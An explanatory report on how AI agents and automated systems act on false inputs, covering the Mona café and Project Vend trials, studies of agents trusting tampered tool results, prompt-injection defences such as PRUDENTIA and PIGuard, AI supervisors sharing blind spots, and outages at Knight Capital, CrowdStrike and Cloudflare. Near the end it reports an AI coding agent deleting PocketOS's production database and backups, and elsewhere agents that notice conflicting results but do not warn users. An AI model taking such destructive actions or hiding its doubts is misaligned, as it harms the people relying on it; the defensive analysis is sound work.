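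Some of Mona's mistakes involved no deception. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, speculated that old orders had dropped out of the agent's context window, leaving it with no record of what it had bought. If she is right, requiring the agent to check a stock list before each order would probably have prevented the problem.

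By early June the café had lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, and Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers found the new manager much harder to manipulate. It also turned down offers that might have been worth taking, such as promotion by an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and wanted something free in return. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that, on a visit after the switch, most of the menu was unavailable because ingredients had run out. An agent that resists tricks can evidently still fail at ordinary work, and a company that tests only for gullibility won't detect those failures.

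GPT-5.5 also drew a false conclusion from accurate records. When the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

Petersson cautions against treating the switch as a fair comparison of the two models, because Gemini managed the café during the publicity after its launch and GPT-5.5 took over in calmer conditions. The café has not recovered since. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the fees for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

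### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Seymour Cash failed as a supervisor in both vending machine trials. Anthropic's explanation is that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic. Seymour Cash's approval added no legal knowledge, and an employee had to tell the agents that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

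A little arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop agent accepts one forged document in ten and that the supervisor does too. If their errors are unrelated, the share of forgeries that passes both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100

If an agent accepts one in ten forgeries and the same ones deceive its supervisor, one in ten still gets through, and the supervisor adds only cost and delay. Two copies of one model will usually be closer to this case than to making independent errors, though different instructions can make their errors differ somewhat.

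Using a different model for the supervisor should help, but neither trial tested this, and it would solve only part of the problem. Seymour Cash learned of the board's decision from Claudius and had no company register to consult. A better model would have received the same forged papers and had nothing to check them against. Andon Labs met this limit when using AI to watch its shop agents for misbehaviour, and reports that in many cases this monitoring cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. The company therefore also exports the agents' histories from time to time and has a reasoning model search them for problems, but this can find a problem only after it has happened.

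### Required procedures and look-ups

Simple procedures helped Project Vend more than an artificial chief executive did. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic required it to research both before answering. Its quoted prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic counts such procedures among the changes with the most impact and compares them to checklists in human organisations.

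Several other changes gave the agent a fact when it needed one. The stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for an item, which made Claudius less likely to sell at a loss. A new tool let it collect payment before ordering, so it no longer had to trust a customer's promise to pay. Anthropic also withheld access to any payment system for purchases, so a person had to approve each one. A separate agent for custom clothing did well too, perhaps because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's.

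Anthropic made these changes while it was also upgrading the model and improving the instructions, and its employees were growing tired of asking for deals. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed. Laboratory results point the same way, though. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave older models questions to research and controlled what their searches returned. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

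| What the searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| A misleading page at first, with correct pages available later | 39.1 |
| Nothing | 22.3 |
| Misleading pages throughout | 4.7 |

A single bad search result did limited damage as long as the agent could still reach good ones. When bad results persisted, the agent did much worse than it did with no search tool. Telling the models to be sceptical brought only modest gains. For a company, this suggests that an instruction to "watch out for fraud" is a weaker defence than a required look-up in a reliable record.

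### How often current agents accept false results

The field trials can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is today. Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have successors. In the vending machine trials, users were invited to cause trouble and had weeks to do it, and the Journal's version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells. A freight company's agent will meet fewer pranksters, but criminals will have more to gain from deceiving it. Real events are also hard to repeat, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem", so Andon Labs now copies an agent's real history into a simulation and replays the decisive moment many times with different models.

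A more systematic study from September 2026, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues), tested 14 models with three kinds of tool and secretly altered what the tools returned. In one search question, the altered results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The researchers counted how often the agent repeated the false content in its final answer, with a separate count for questions that the model had answered correctly without any tool.

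| Source of the false content | Accepted, average of 14 models | Lowest and highest model | Accepted when the model could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Another agent's summary of a document | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| A program that does calculations | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

The first column of percentages slightly exaggerates the problem, since agents are meant to rely on their search tools for facts they don't have. The results in the last column are harder to excuse. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading false search results, so a lack of information can't fully explain why agents accept false claims.

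AI agents can accept false claims even when they notice a conflict. In the calculation tests, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the cases where they gave the false result. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of answers containing false content warned the user about it. A company that reads its agent's answers but not its reasoning would miss nearly all of this doubt.

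In a harder test with long documents, agents accepted a false claim in another agent's reading report 94.7% of the time. This matters for companies whose agents work from one another's records. A supervising agent that reads only its subordinate's summaries relies on them in much the same way.

Newer and larger models accept false claims less often, but still too often to be relied on. Yang and colleagues ran part of the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four accepted the false answer about half the time. Even when they had answered correctly without searching, they accepted it in 33% to 40% of cases. Among the 14 models in the main study, the larger ones were generally more resistant, with some exceptions. Muse Glimmer-30B accepted only 4.9% of false calculations but 67.7% of false search results, so a model that does well with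 one tool may do badly with another. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more resistant. But Bronder's experiments with Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.8, show that the weakness had not disappeared by August.

Instructions helped a little here too. When the researchers told six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, acceptance of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. The improvement may have been so small because a second search can return the same false answer. Training the models to resist false results also helped little, and some methods made them less accurate when the tools were right.

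Business records are probably a harder case than these tests. A model may have learned about Laika in training, but it can't have learned whether truck 418 is late this morning. In the search tests, models accepted false claims more often about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change.

The same weakness affects ordinary online shoppers. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported in November that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that the agents many people now use to buy things often can't tell the difference. "Often" is not a measured rate, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. A copied shop can have the real retailer's logo and, word for word, its product descriptions and returns policy, so an agent that judges the shop by its pages will find nothing wrong. The invented distributor's agent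 could make the same mistake when it searches the web for a second yoghurt supplier, and order a whole truckload from a fake one.

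## How to check an input before acting on it

A message can come from the right sender, arrive unchanged and still be false. A company checking an input therefore needs to find out who sent it, whether anyone altered it, and whether it is true. These messages about truck 418, which a hypothetical distributor expects at 10:00, show how the answers can differ.

| Message | From the carrier? | Unaltered? | True? |
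|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier reports a real breakdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The carrier invents a breakdown | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hacker changes the carrier's "10:30" to "16:30" on the way | Yes | No | No |
| A thief poses as the carrier and invents a breakdown | No | Yes | No |
| A passing driver emails that the truck has broken down | No | Yes | Yes |

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a number that the sender's software calculates from the message and a secret key. The recipient's software checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. A valid signature shows that someone with the carrier's secret key signed exactly this text. The check would expose the hacker and the thief in the table, but it would also accept the carrier's report of an invented breakdown and reject the passing driver's true report.

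The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has a family of standards for signed digital documents, which could include a carrier's licence or insurance certificate. By May 2025 all but two were final, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the main standard, warns: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

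Signatures also fail when a thief steals the key or buys the company that holds it. If someone resends last week's genuine delay notice today, its signature will still be valid, so the signed text should include a date and a shipment number. Signatures still stop simple forgeries, and a carrier that has signed a false report will find it hard to deny having sent it.

### Calling back on a number already on file

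An employee can confirm a message through a second channel by contacting the supposed sender using details that did not come from the message. If an email changes Thursday's delivery address, the employee phones the customer on the number in the contract file, not the one in the email. A thief who controls the customer's email would then also need to control the phone. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) advises companies to verify shipment requests and pickups by secondary methods like this before releasing a load.

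The phone number used for the check must have been on file before the fraud began. According to the FBI, thieves who take over a carrier's accounts also change its contact details with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the American trucking regulator, so a broker who looks up the carrier there may end up phoning the thieves. A change of phone number should therefore be confirmed by calling the old number. This method protects least on a broker's first job with a carrier, when the broker has no earlier number on file.

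Verisk reports that some criminals also compromise software-based phone systems, so a call to the right number can reach the wrong person. If the call reaches an honest employee at the carrier who reads "16:00" from the same screen that produced the message, it confirms who sent the message but provides no new evidence about the truck, whereas the driver could say where it is.

Someone must also have time to make the call. Verisk warns that thin staffing and time pressure around holidays make impersonation easier. Of the 273 thefts it recorded around Labor Day from 2021 to 2025, 71% fell on the two working days before the long weekend and the two after it. Those are four of the seven days in the period, or 57%, so thefts were only moderately concentrated on them.

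Evidence that such checks reduce theft is mostly indirect. Verisk, which sells data for fighting fraud, says the industry's anti-fraud tools are working because they force criminals into more elaborate schemes. The number of incidents has fallen, which fits this claim, but Verisk attributes the fall partly to less activity by domestic criminal groups.

### Why independence matters

A source is independent if it would not be wrong for the same reason as the input. If a carrier claims to have delivered 61 pallets, the supermarket's own count is a good independent source. The supermarket would have to pay for any missing pallet it counted as delivered, so it has a reason to count carefully and no reason to help the carrier. Sometimes the only independent source is a person who goes to look, as at the railway bridge in Lancaster.

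The arithmetic for an AI agent and its supervisor also applies to data sources. If two sources are each wrong on 1% of records and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of records, or 2 in 20,000. If both copy the same feed, they share its errors and are both wrong on 1% of records, or 200 in 20,000.

A company that compares the copies would also find no disagreements, while two independent sources with these error rates would disagree on about 396 of the 20,000 records. Constant agreement between two data suppliers is therefore a reason to ask where each gets its data.

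Most real pairs of sources fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a little copying makes them much more likely to be wrong on the same record. If one error in ten has a shared cause, both sources will be wrong on about 22 records, roughly eleven times as many as if they were fully independent.

Asking several AI models the same question may not provide independent checks, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

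Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't solve the problem, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

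These results suggest that using a different model as Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, would have added less protection than if the models' errors were unrelated.

### Plausibility tests and multiple sensors

A physical plausibility test checks whether what a record describes could have happened. If a tracker places truck 418 in one city at 10:00 and in another, 600 km away, at 11:00, at least one of the positions or times is wrong, because no truck can drive at 600 km/h. Similar rules can reject a 40-tonne load on a small van, or a delivery receipt dated before the truck left. Software can run these tests on every record with very little computing power.

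A failed test doesn't show which record is wrong, or why. Someone may have spoofed the satellite signal, but a clock may also be set to the wrong time zone, or a mechanic may have moved the tracker to another truck. The limits also need to allow for measurement error. If two readings are a minute apart and one is off by a kilometre, a parked truck appears to be driving at 60 km/h.

Like other filters for odd values, these tests mainly catch equipment faults and crude fakes. A fraudster who knows the rule's speed limit can invent positions that imply a speed below it.

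Using several sensors can catch errors that look plausible. If a trailer's only thermometer is stuck at 4°C, a warm trailer looks cold. With two thermometers, the software can detect that they disagree but can't tell which is right. With three, it can use the middle reading, so a single broken thermometer does no harm.

This arrangement fails when the sensors share a weakness. Three thermometers next to the cooling unit may all show 4°C while the yoghurt by the door warms to 12°C. If one of the three hangs by the door, taking the middle reading discards the only measurement that shows the problem. An alarm for large differences between the readings would catch it. Two satellite receivers on one truck will likewise follow the same spoofed signal, but a camera that reads number plates at the warehouse gate doesn't depend on satellites.

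### Keeping outside text from giving orders

Prompt injection calls for a different defence. In one family of designs, text from outside can supply facts to an agent but cannot choose its actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a design of this kind called PRUDENTIA, developed mainly at Microsoft. At the distributor, it would handle a carrier's email as follows:

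1. The software labels the email as untrusted and stores it under a placeholder. The model that plans the work learns that there is an email but doesn't see the text.
2. If the plan requires a fact from the email, such as an arrival time, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the email can distort its answer but can't make it send money.
3. Before any consequential action, such as a payment, an ordinary program checks the labels. If untrusted text could have influenced the decision to act, the program blocks the action until a person approves it.

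Sometimes the planning model has to read the text of an email itself. PRUDENTIA can then prompt a person to vouch for the whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, the person answers one request instead of ten. The model can also read the email without anyone vouching for it, but its later consequential actions will then need approval. The model is given these rules in advance, so it can look for a plan that requires few approvals.

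The researchers compared PRUDENTIA with an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5 to carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| | Ordinary agent | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| Tasks completed without any approval | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| Approvals needed across all completed tasks | 52.0 | 7.3 |

The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request. In a separate test on simulated websites with four older models, injected instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA.

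The protection makes each task more expensive. With GPT-4o, the only model for which the researchers could estimate prices, model fees were about 4 to 6 cents per task under PRUDENTIA, compared with about 0.4 to 1.1 cents under a simpler labelling system. At 20,000 tasks a day, that would add roughly $600 to $1,000 a day. GPT-4o also completed fewer tasks with PRUDENTIA than the ordinary agent did, 61.4% against 72.2%, so the gain in the table seems to depend on a strong model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a similar drop for an earlier design on which PRUDENTIA builds. That design cut successful injections from 152 to none, but GPT-4o's completion rate for banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%.

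PRUDENTIA doesn't check whether information is true. If the email falsely gives an arrival time of 16:00, the second model will extract "16:00", and the agent may rebook the dock. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also don't protect against a model that misunderstands its task or makes something up. Designers can reduce the harm by limiting which details may come from outside. For example, the distributor could accept an arrival time from an email but take the bank account for a payment only from its own supplier file.

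Such designs may not work for every kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two similar controls to agents that type commands directly into a computer, and neither clearly reduced successful injections. One also cut the agents' useful work by 64% to 75% with three of the four models measured. These results may not hold for the original designs.

Labels can also spread so widely that they stop being useful. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of more than 9,000 tasks in which restrictive labels reached more of an agent system's actions as tasks grew longer. At the distributor, the label on one carrier's email could spread to the tracking agent, then to the booking agent that uses the tracking agent's output, then to the agent that pays the bill. Connecting agents directly and giving the sensitive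 tools to only a few agents each reduced the spread but did not prevent it, so long tasks will still need a safe way to remove a label.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

A company can also run a detector, a program that flags records likely to be false. Suppose the distributor's detector flags 95% of false records and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. The 2% false-alarm rate is plausible. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) reports a rate of 1.49% for a program that compares an agent's actions with its user's instructions, though that is easier than judging whether a truck is late.

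The distributor's engine takes 20,000 actions a day, and 20 of them rest on a false record. If each action uses one record, the daily alerts are:

False records: 20 × 0.95 = 19 alerts

True records: 19,980 × 0.02 = about 400 alerts

Total: 19 + 400 = 419 alerts

419 × 3 minutes = 1,257 minutes, or about 21 hours

Staff would need 21 hours a day to review the alerts at three minutes each, and only one alert in 22 would be for a record that is actually false. The detector is good at recognising both true and false records, but true records outnumber false ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on true records produces most of the alerts.

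The share of false records, known as the base rate, therefore matters as much as the quality of the detector. In American logistics data from IDScan.net, a company that sells identity checks, fraud attempts rose from 0.53% of checks in 2023 to 1.66% in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Logistics ID Fraud Attempts Spiked 200 Percent in Two Years, Report Says*. Here is what the same detector would do with 20,000 checks at each rate.

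| Share of false records | Alerts | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the distributor) | 419 | 5% |
| 0.53% | 499 | 20% |
| 1.66% | 709 | 44% |

The same software could seem nearly useless for checking arrival times and valuable for checking drivers' identity papers. A company should therefore estimate how often its own records are false before it buys a detector. A vendor's test with equal numbers of true and false records would make almost any product look good.

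If the detector caught all 20 false records instead of 19, staff would have only one more alert to review. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would save them about ten hours a day.

A second automatic test can cut the work further. Suppose the software compares each flagged record with the gate camera, and this comparison still flags 95% of the false records but only 10% of the true ones. Staff would then receive 18 real alerts and 40 false alarms, about three hours of work, but one more false record a day would be missed. These savings depend on the two tests making mistakes for different reasons. If both misread the same unusual but honest deliveries, most of the false alarms would remain.

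### When checking costs more than it saves

Counting only wages, the distributor's checks cost less than the errors they could prevent. At €40 an hour, 21 hours of review cost €840 a day. The 19 false records would have cost €7,600 at the average of €400 each, so the company saves €6,760 if the reviewers judge every alert correctly.

Delay is the more serious cost. While staff work through the queue, about 400 true records wait with the false ones. A replacement order may miss the supplier's deadline, or a truck may be stuck at the gate. If holding up a true record costs more than about €17 on average (€6,760 divided by 400), the company would do better to let all 419 actions go ahead, or at least to review only those with enough money at stake.

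Software that blocks inputs without asking anyone can reduce useful work even more. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a program that screens text for prompt injections, with the AI model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks, which succeeded less than 10% of the time without it, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks tailored to the defence still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

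The objection also applies to actions that are easy to reverse, such as a notice to a supermarket, and to any check that repeats the original source.

The cost argument against checking is much weaker for the release of valuable freight. FleetOwner reports that the average stolen load with a documented loss was worth $448,456 in the first nine months of 2026. If a call to the carrier takes $5 of staff time, calling before every pickup pays for itself if it prevents one such theft in about 90,000 pickups. A few very large thefts raise that average, but even for $30,000 loads of yoghurt, preventing one theft in 6,000 pickups would cover the cost of the calls.

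## Why scale multiplies small errors

No practical check catches every false record. The harm from those that get through depends on how many actions the AI system takes, how long it acts before someone stops it, and how many of its actions rely on the same faulty data.

### Volume, speed and shared cause

Volume produces a steady loss that a company can predict:

Expected loss = actions × error rate × loss per error

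The distributor's engine handles 20,000 messages a day with an error rate of 0.001, and each error costs €400, so its errors cost €8,000 a day. A clerk with the same error rate who handled 50 messages a day would make one mistake every 20 working days, at an average cost of €20 a day. The engine's errors cost 400 times as much because it handles 400 times as many messages.

Speed matters when a fault repeats until someone stops it. The harm then depends on the detection delay, which is the time between the first wrong action and the moment the system stops:

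Damage = wrong actions per hour × detection delay in hours × loss per error

SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced a rule for stockbrokers, gives an example. A trading program malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the problem, the result is:

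1,000 × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

A person typing one order a minute would have sent two orders in that time, worth $12,000 together.

A shared cause is a single false table or rule that misleads many actions at once. Suppose an overnight update shifts the distributor's product table by one row, so that the code for yoghurt now stands for cream, the code for cream stands for butter, and so on. Every order, dock booking, notice and payment that uses a product code is now wrong. The engine takes about 833 actions an hour, and an employee notices after four hours:

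833 × 4 = about 3,300 wrong actions

3,300 × €400 = about €1.3 million

Scattered errors would take five and a half months to cost that much. The engine is working at its usual speed, but the table has raised its error rate from 0.1% to 100%.

This calculation assumes that every action uses the table and that the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If only one action in ten used the table, the loss would be about €130,000. If the engine did all its work in ten hours of the day, the same four-hour delay could cost €3.2 million.

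### Why the average hides the risk

Shared causes also make losses much less predictable. Statisticians measure how widely a total swings around its average by its variance. Suppose there are *n* actions, the loss from each has variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the total loss is then:

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula adds σ² for each of the *n* actions and ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different actions. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the bracket equals 1. With 20,000 actions and a correlation of only 0.01, the bracket becomes:

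1 + 19,999 × 0.01 = about 201

The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance, so it is about 14 times (√201) as large as it would be with independent errors.

For the distributor, the average stays at 20 wrong actions a day, but the standard deviation rises from about 4.5 to about 63. The count can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide means many days have few or no errors and an occasional day has hundreds.

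With a correlation of 0.01, when one action is wrong, the chance that any other given action is also wrong rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Even a correlation of 0.00015 would double the standard deviation.

Independent errors average out over a large number of transactions, as companies often expect, but even a slight correlation between errors limits this. With a correlation of 0.01, 20,000 actions average out no better than about 100 independent ones, and adding more actions would barely help.

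Average losses can therefore give a false sense of safety. If the product table became corrupted on one day in 1,000, the average daily loss of €8,000 would rise by only about €1,300. In roughly seven years out of ten it wouldn't happen at all, so a manager looking at that year's daily losses would see no sign of the risk.

### Knight Capital's 212 orders

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted 45 minutes. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order in the case, traces the loss to an incomplete software installation:

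1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made the function stop once a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again.
2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.
3. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with that switch on reached the eighth server and started the old function, which no longer had a working stop.

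The server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending orders to the market for each of them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The repeated orders led to more than 4 million trades with an average loss of about $115 each, so no single trade needed to be disastrous.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 error emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

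The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. By the end, Knight had positions worth about $6.65 billion. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen displayed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

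Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

An earlier loss at Knight involved false information more directly. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm tightened the controls on that system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

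### CrowdStrike's untested field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent small updates about new kinds of attack. The company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Those 78 minutes were enough to affect about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

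CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. A template for the updates defined 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first few updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. When the July update required a particular value there, the software tried to read one that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

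CrowdStrike had a program that checked every update before release, but it passed the faulty file because it made the same assumption as the template, that there would be 21 values. Earlier updates had succeeded without using the 21st field, which added false confidence.

CrowdStrike already released full versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent small updates to every connected machine at once. Since the failure, it has released these updates to successively larger groups, waiting and taking measurements between stages, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

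### Cloudflare's five-minute file

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites and uses a machine learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. A program rebuilds the model's list of input features every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the program list many features twice. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the list grew past 200, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites received error pages.

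The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31. Quick detection was of limited use because staff did not know what to switch off, and the program kept producing and distributing new files until they stopped it at 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors.

Two coincidences misled the investigators. Engineers were updating the database in steps, so for a while the program produced good files on some runs and bad files on others. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which the company hosted outside its own network, also went down for an unrelated reason.

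An older version of the software, still in use for some customers, kept running on the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people. This failure is more like a fabricated input than the crash was, because each score was in the right format and other systems acted on it.

On 5 December a different faulty change disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The common factor, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), was that the company sent settings changes worldwide within seconds, whereas it tested new software on its own employees' traffic before releasing it more widely.

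### What carries over to fabricated inputs

Knight and CrowdStrike released faulty software or updates, and Cloudflare's program produced a malformed file, so none of these three failures began with an invented event. The arithmetic still applies to fabrications, because the number of wrong actions doesn't depend on why the input was wrong.

False information could take much longer to detect than a crash, because an engine that accepts a fabricated record keeps working normally.

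Many fabrications also affect fewer actions than these failures do. An invented breakdown of truck 418 affects only the actions that concern that truck. False information is more dangerous in data that many actions share, such as the bank account in a supplier's file. If a criminal changes that account, every payment to the supplier will go to the criminal until someone notices. Satellite spoofing can also affect many actions at once. Errors can also grow as they pass from one company to the next through successive orders.

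### Caps, staged release, stops and undo periods

An action limit is a fixed rule that caps what the engine may do, whatever it has concluded. The rule works without detecting false data, so it can reduce the harm from a fabrication that has passed every other check.

Spending caps and rate caps work best against large numbers of actions in a short time. If a fault made the distributor's engine repeat a €6,000 replacement order every second, it would order €3.6 million of yoghurt in ten minutes. A cap of €60,000 a day on replacement orders would stop it after ten orders. A rate cap of three replacement orders an hour would slow the losses enough for someone to notice the fault.

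Caps also block legitimate actions. If snow delays 15 trucks in one day, the €60,000 cap blocks five orders that the supermarkets need, unless an employee raises the limit. A cap on the number of actions would not stop the errors caused by the corrupted product table, because the engine would still act at its usual rate.

Amazon had an outage in October 2025 that lasted about 14 and a half hours, by the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Its load balancers distribute traffic among machines and can withdraw capacity when automatic health checks fail. If the checks are wrong, this can remove healthy machines. After the outage, Amazon planned a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way (InfoQ, 2025). It also switched off, worldwide, the automation that had caused the outage until it had fixed the underlying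 fault.

Staged release limits the errors that a shared cause can produce. If the distributor used a new product table for only 5% of its actions at first, a corrupted table would affect about 42 actions an hour instead of 833. But correct updates would also take longer to reach the other 95%. Cloudflare had a good reason to send its bot data everywhere quickly, because attackers change their methods. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staging makes little sense for smaller companies, because it takes a lot of work to build and slows every later change. For a distributor, a simpler version may be enough, such as trying each new table on one product group for an hour.

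Staging can also miss a fault that only particular data triggers. In 2025 Google released new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release. On 12 June someone added a policy record with blank fields. Google's systems copied the record around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Willison (2025) quotes this account from Google's report. According to the copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer, a switch for enabling the feature one region at a time would have exposed the fault earlier. A company therefore needs to stage changes to important data as well as to software.

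An automatic stop shortens the detection delay. The distributor could halt its engine if suppliers reject more than 5% of orders within ten minutes, or if orders for any product reach three times last week's level. An overly sensitive threshold will stop legitimate work, and each hour stopped leaves about 833 actions waiting.

The company must also decide what happens after a stop. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features did, in a sense, detect the bad file, but the software crashed when it could have kept the previous list. Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that its systems now reject unreadable data and use the last good version where possible. They also release most settings changes gradually and reverse them automatically if measurements worsen.

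People need a way to stop the system without relying on it. During the November outage, Cloudflare's own security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed, and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 employees.

An undo period is a delay between a decision and its irreversible effect. The distributor could hold each supplier order for 30 minutes before sending it, or negotiate free cancellation until the supplier loads the goods. A fault detected within this period does no lasting harm. If detection takes longer, the distributor can cancel only the most recent actions.

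The table applies these measures to the corrupted product table. It assumes that cancelling an action within the undo period costs nothing.

| Protection | Wrong actions that take effect | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, fault found after four hours | 3,333 | €1.33 million |
| 30-minute undo period, fault found after four hours | 2,917 | €1.17 million |
| New table used for 5% of actions, fault found after four hours | 167 | €67,000 |
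| Automatic stop after ten minutes | 139 | €56,000 |
| Automatic stop after ten minutes and a 30-minute undo period | 0 | €0 |

The undo period alone prevents only an eighth of the loss, but the undo period and a fast stop together prevent all of it. The figures for the automatic stop are optimistic for fabricated inputs because they assume an alarm within ten minutes, and such inputs may trigger one later or not at all.

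Some actions need an undo period even when people are watching. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an April 2026 case in which an AI agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental software company, and deleted its database and backups. No person could have understood and stopped the deletion in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that a single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway, could erase both at once without confirmation. According to the website Botcrawl, Railway later recovered the data and introduced a delay before such deletions.

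### The American rule for brokers

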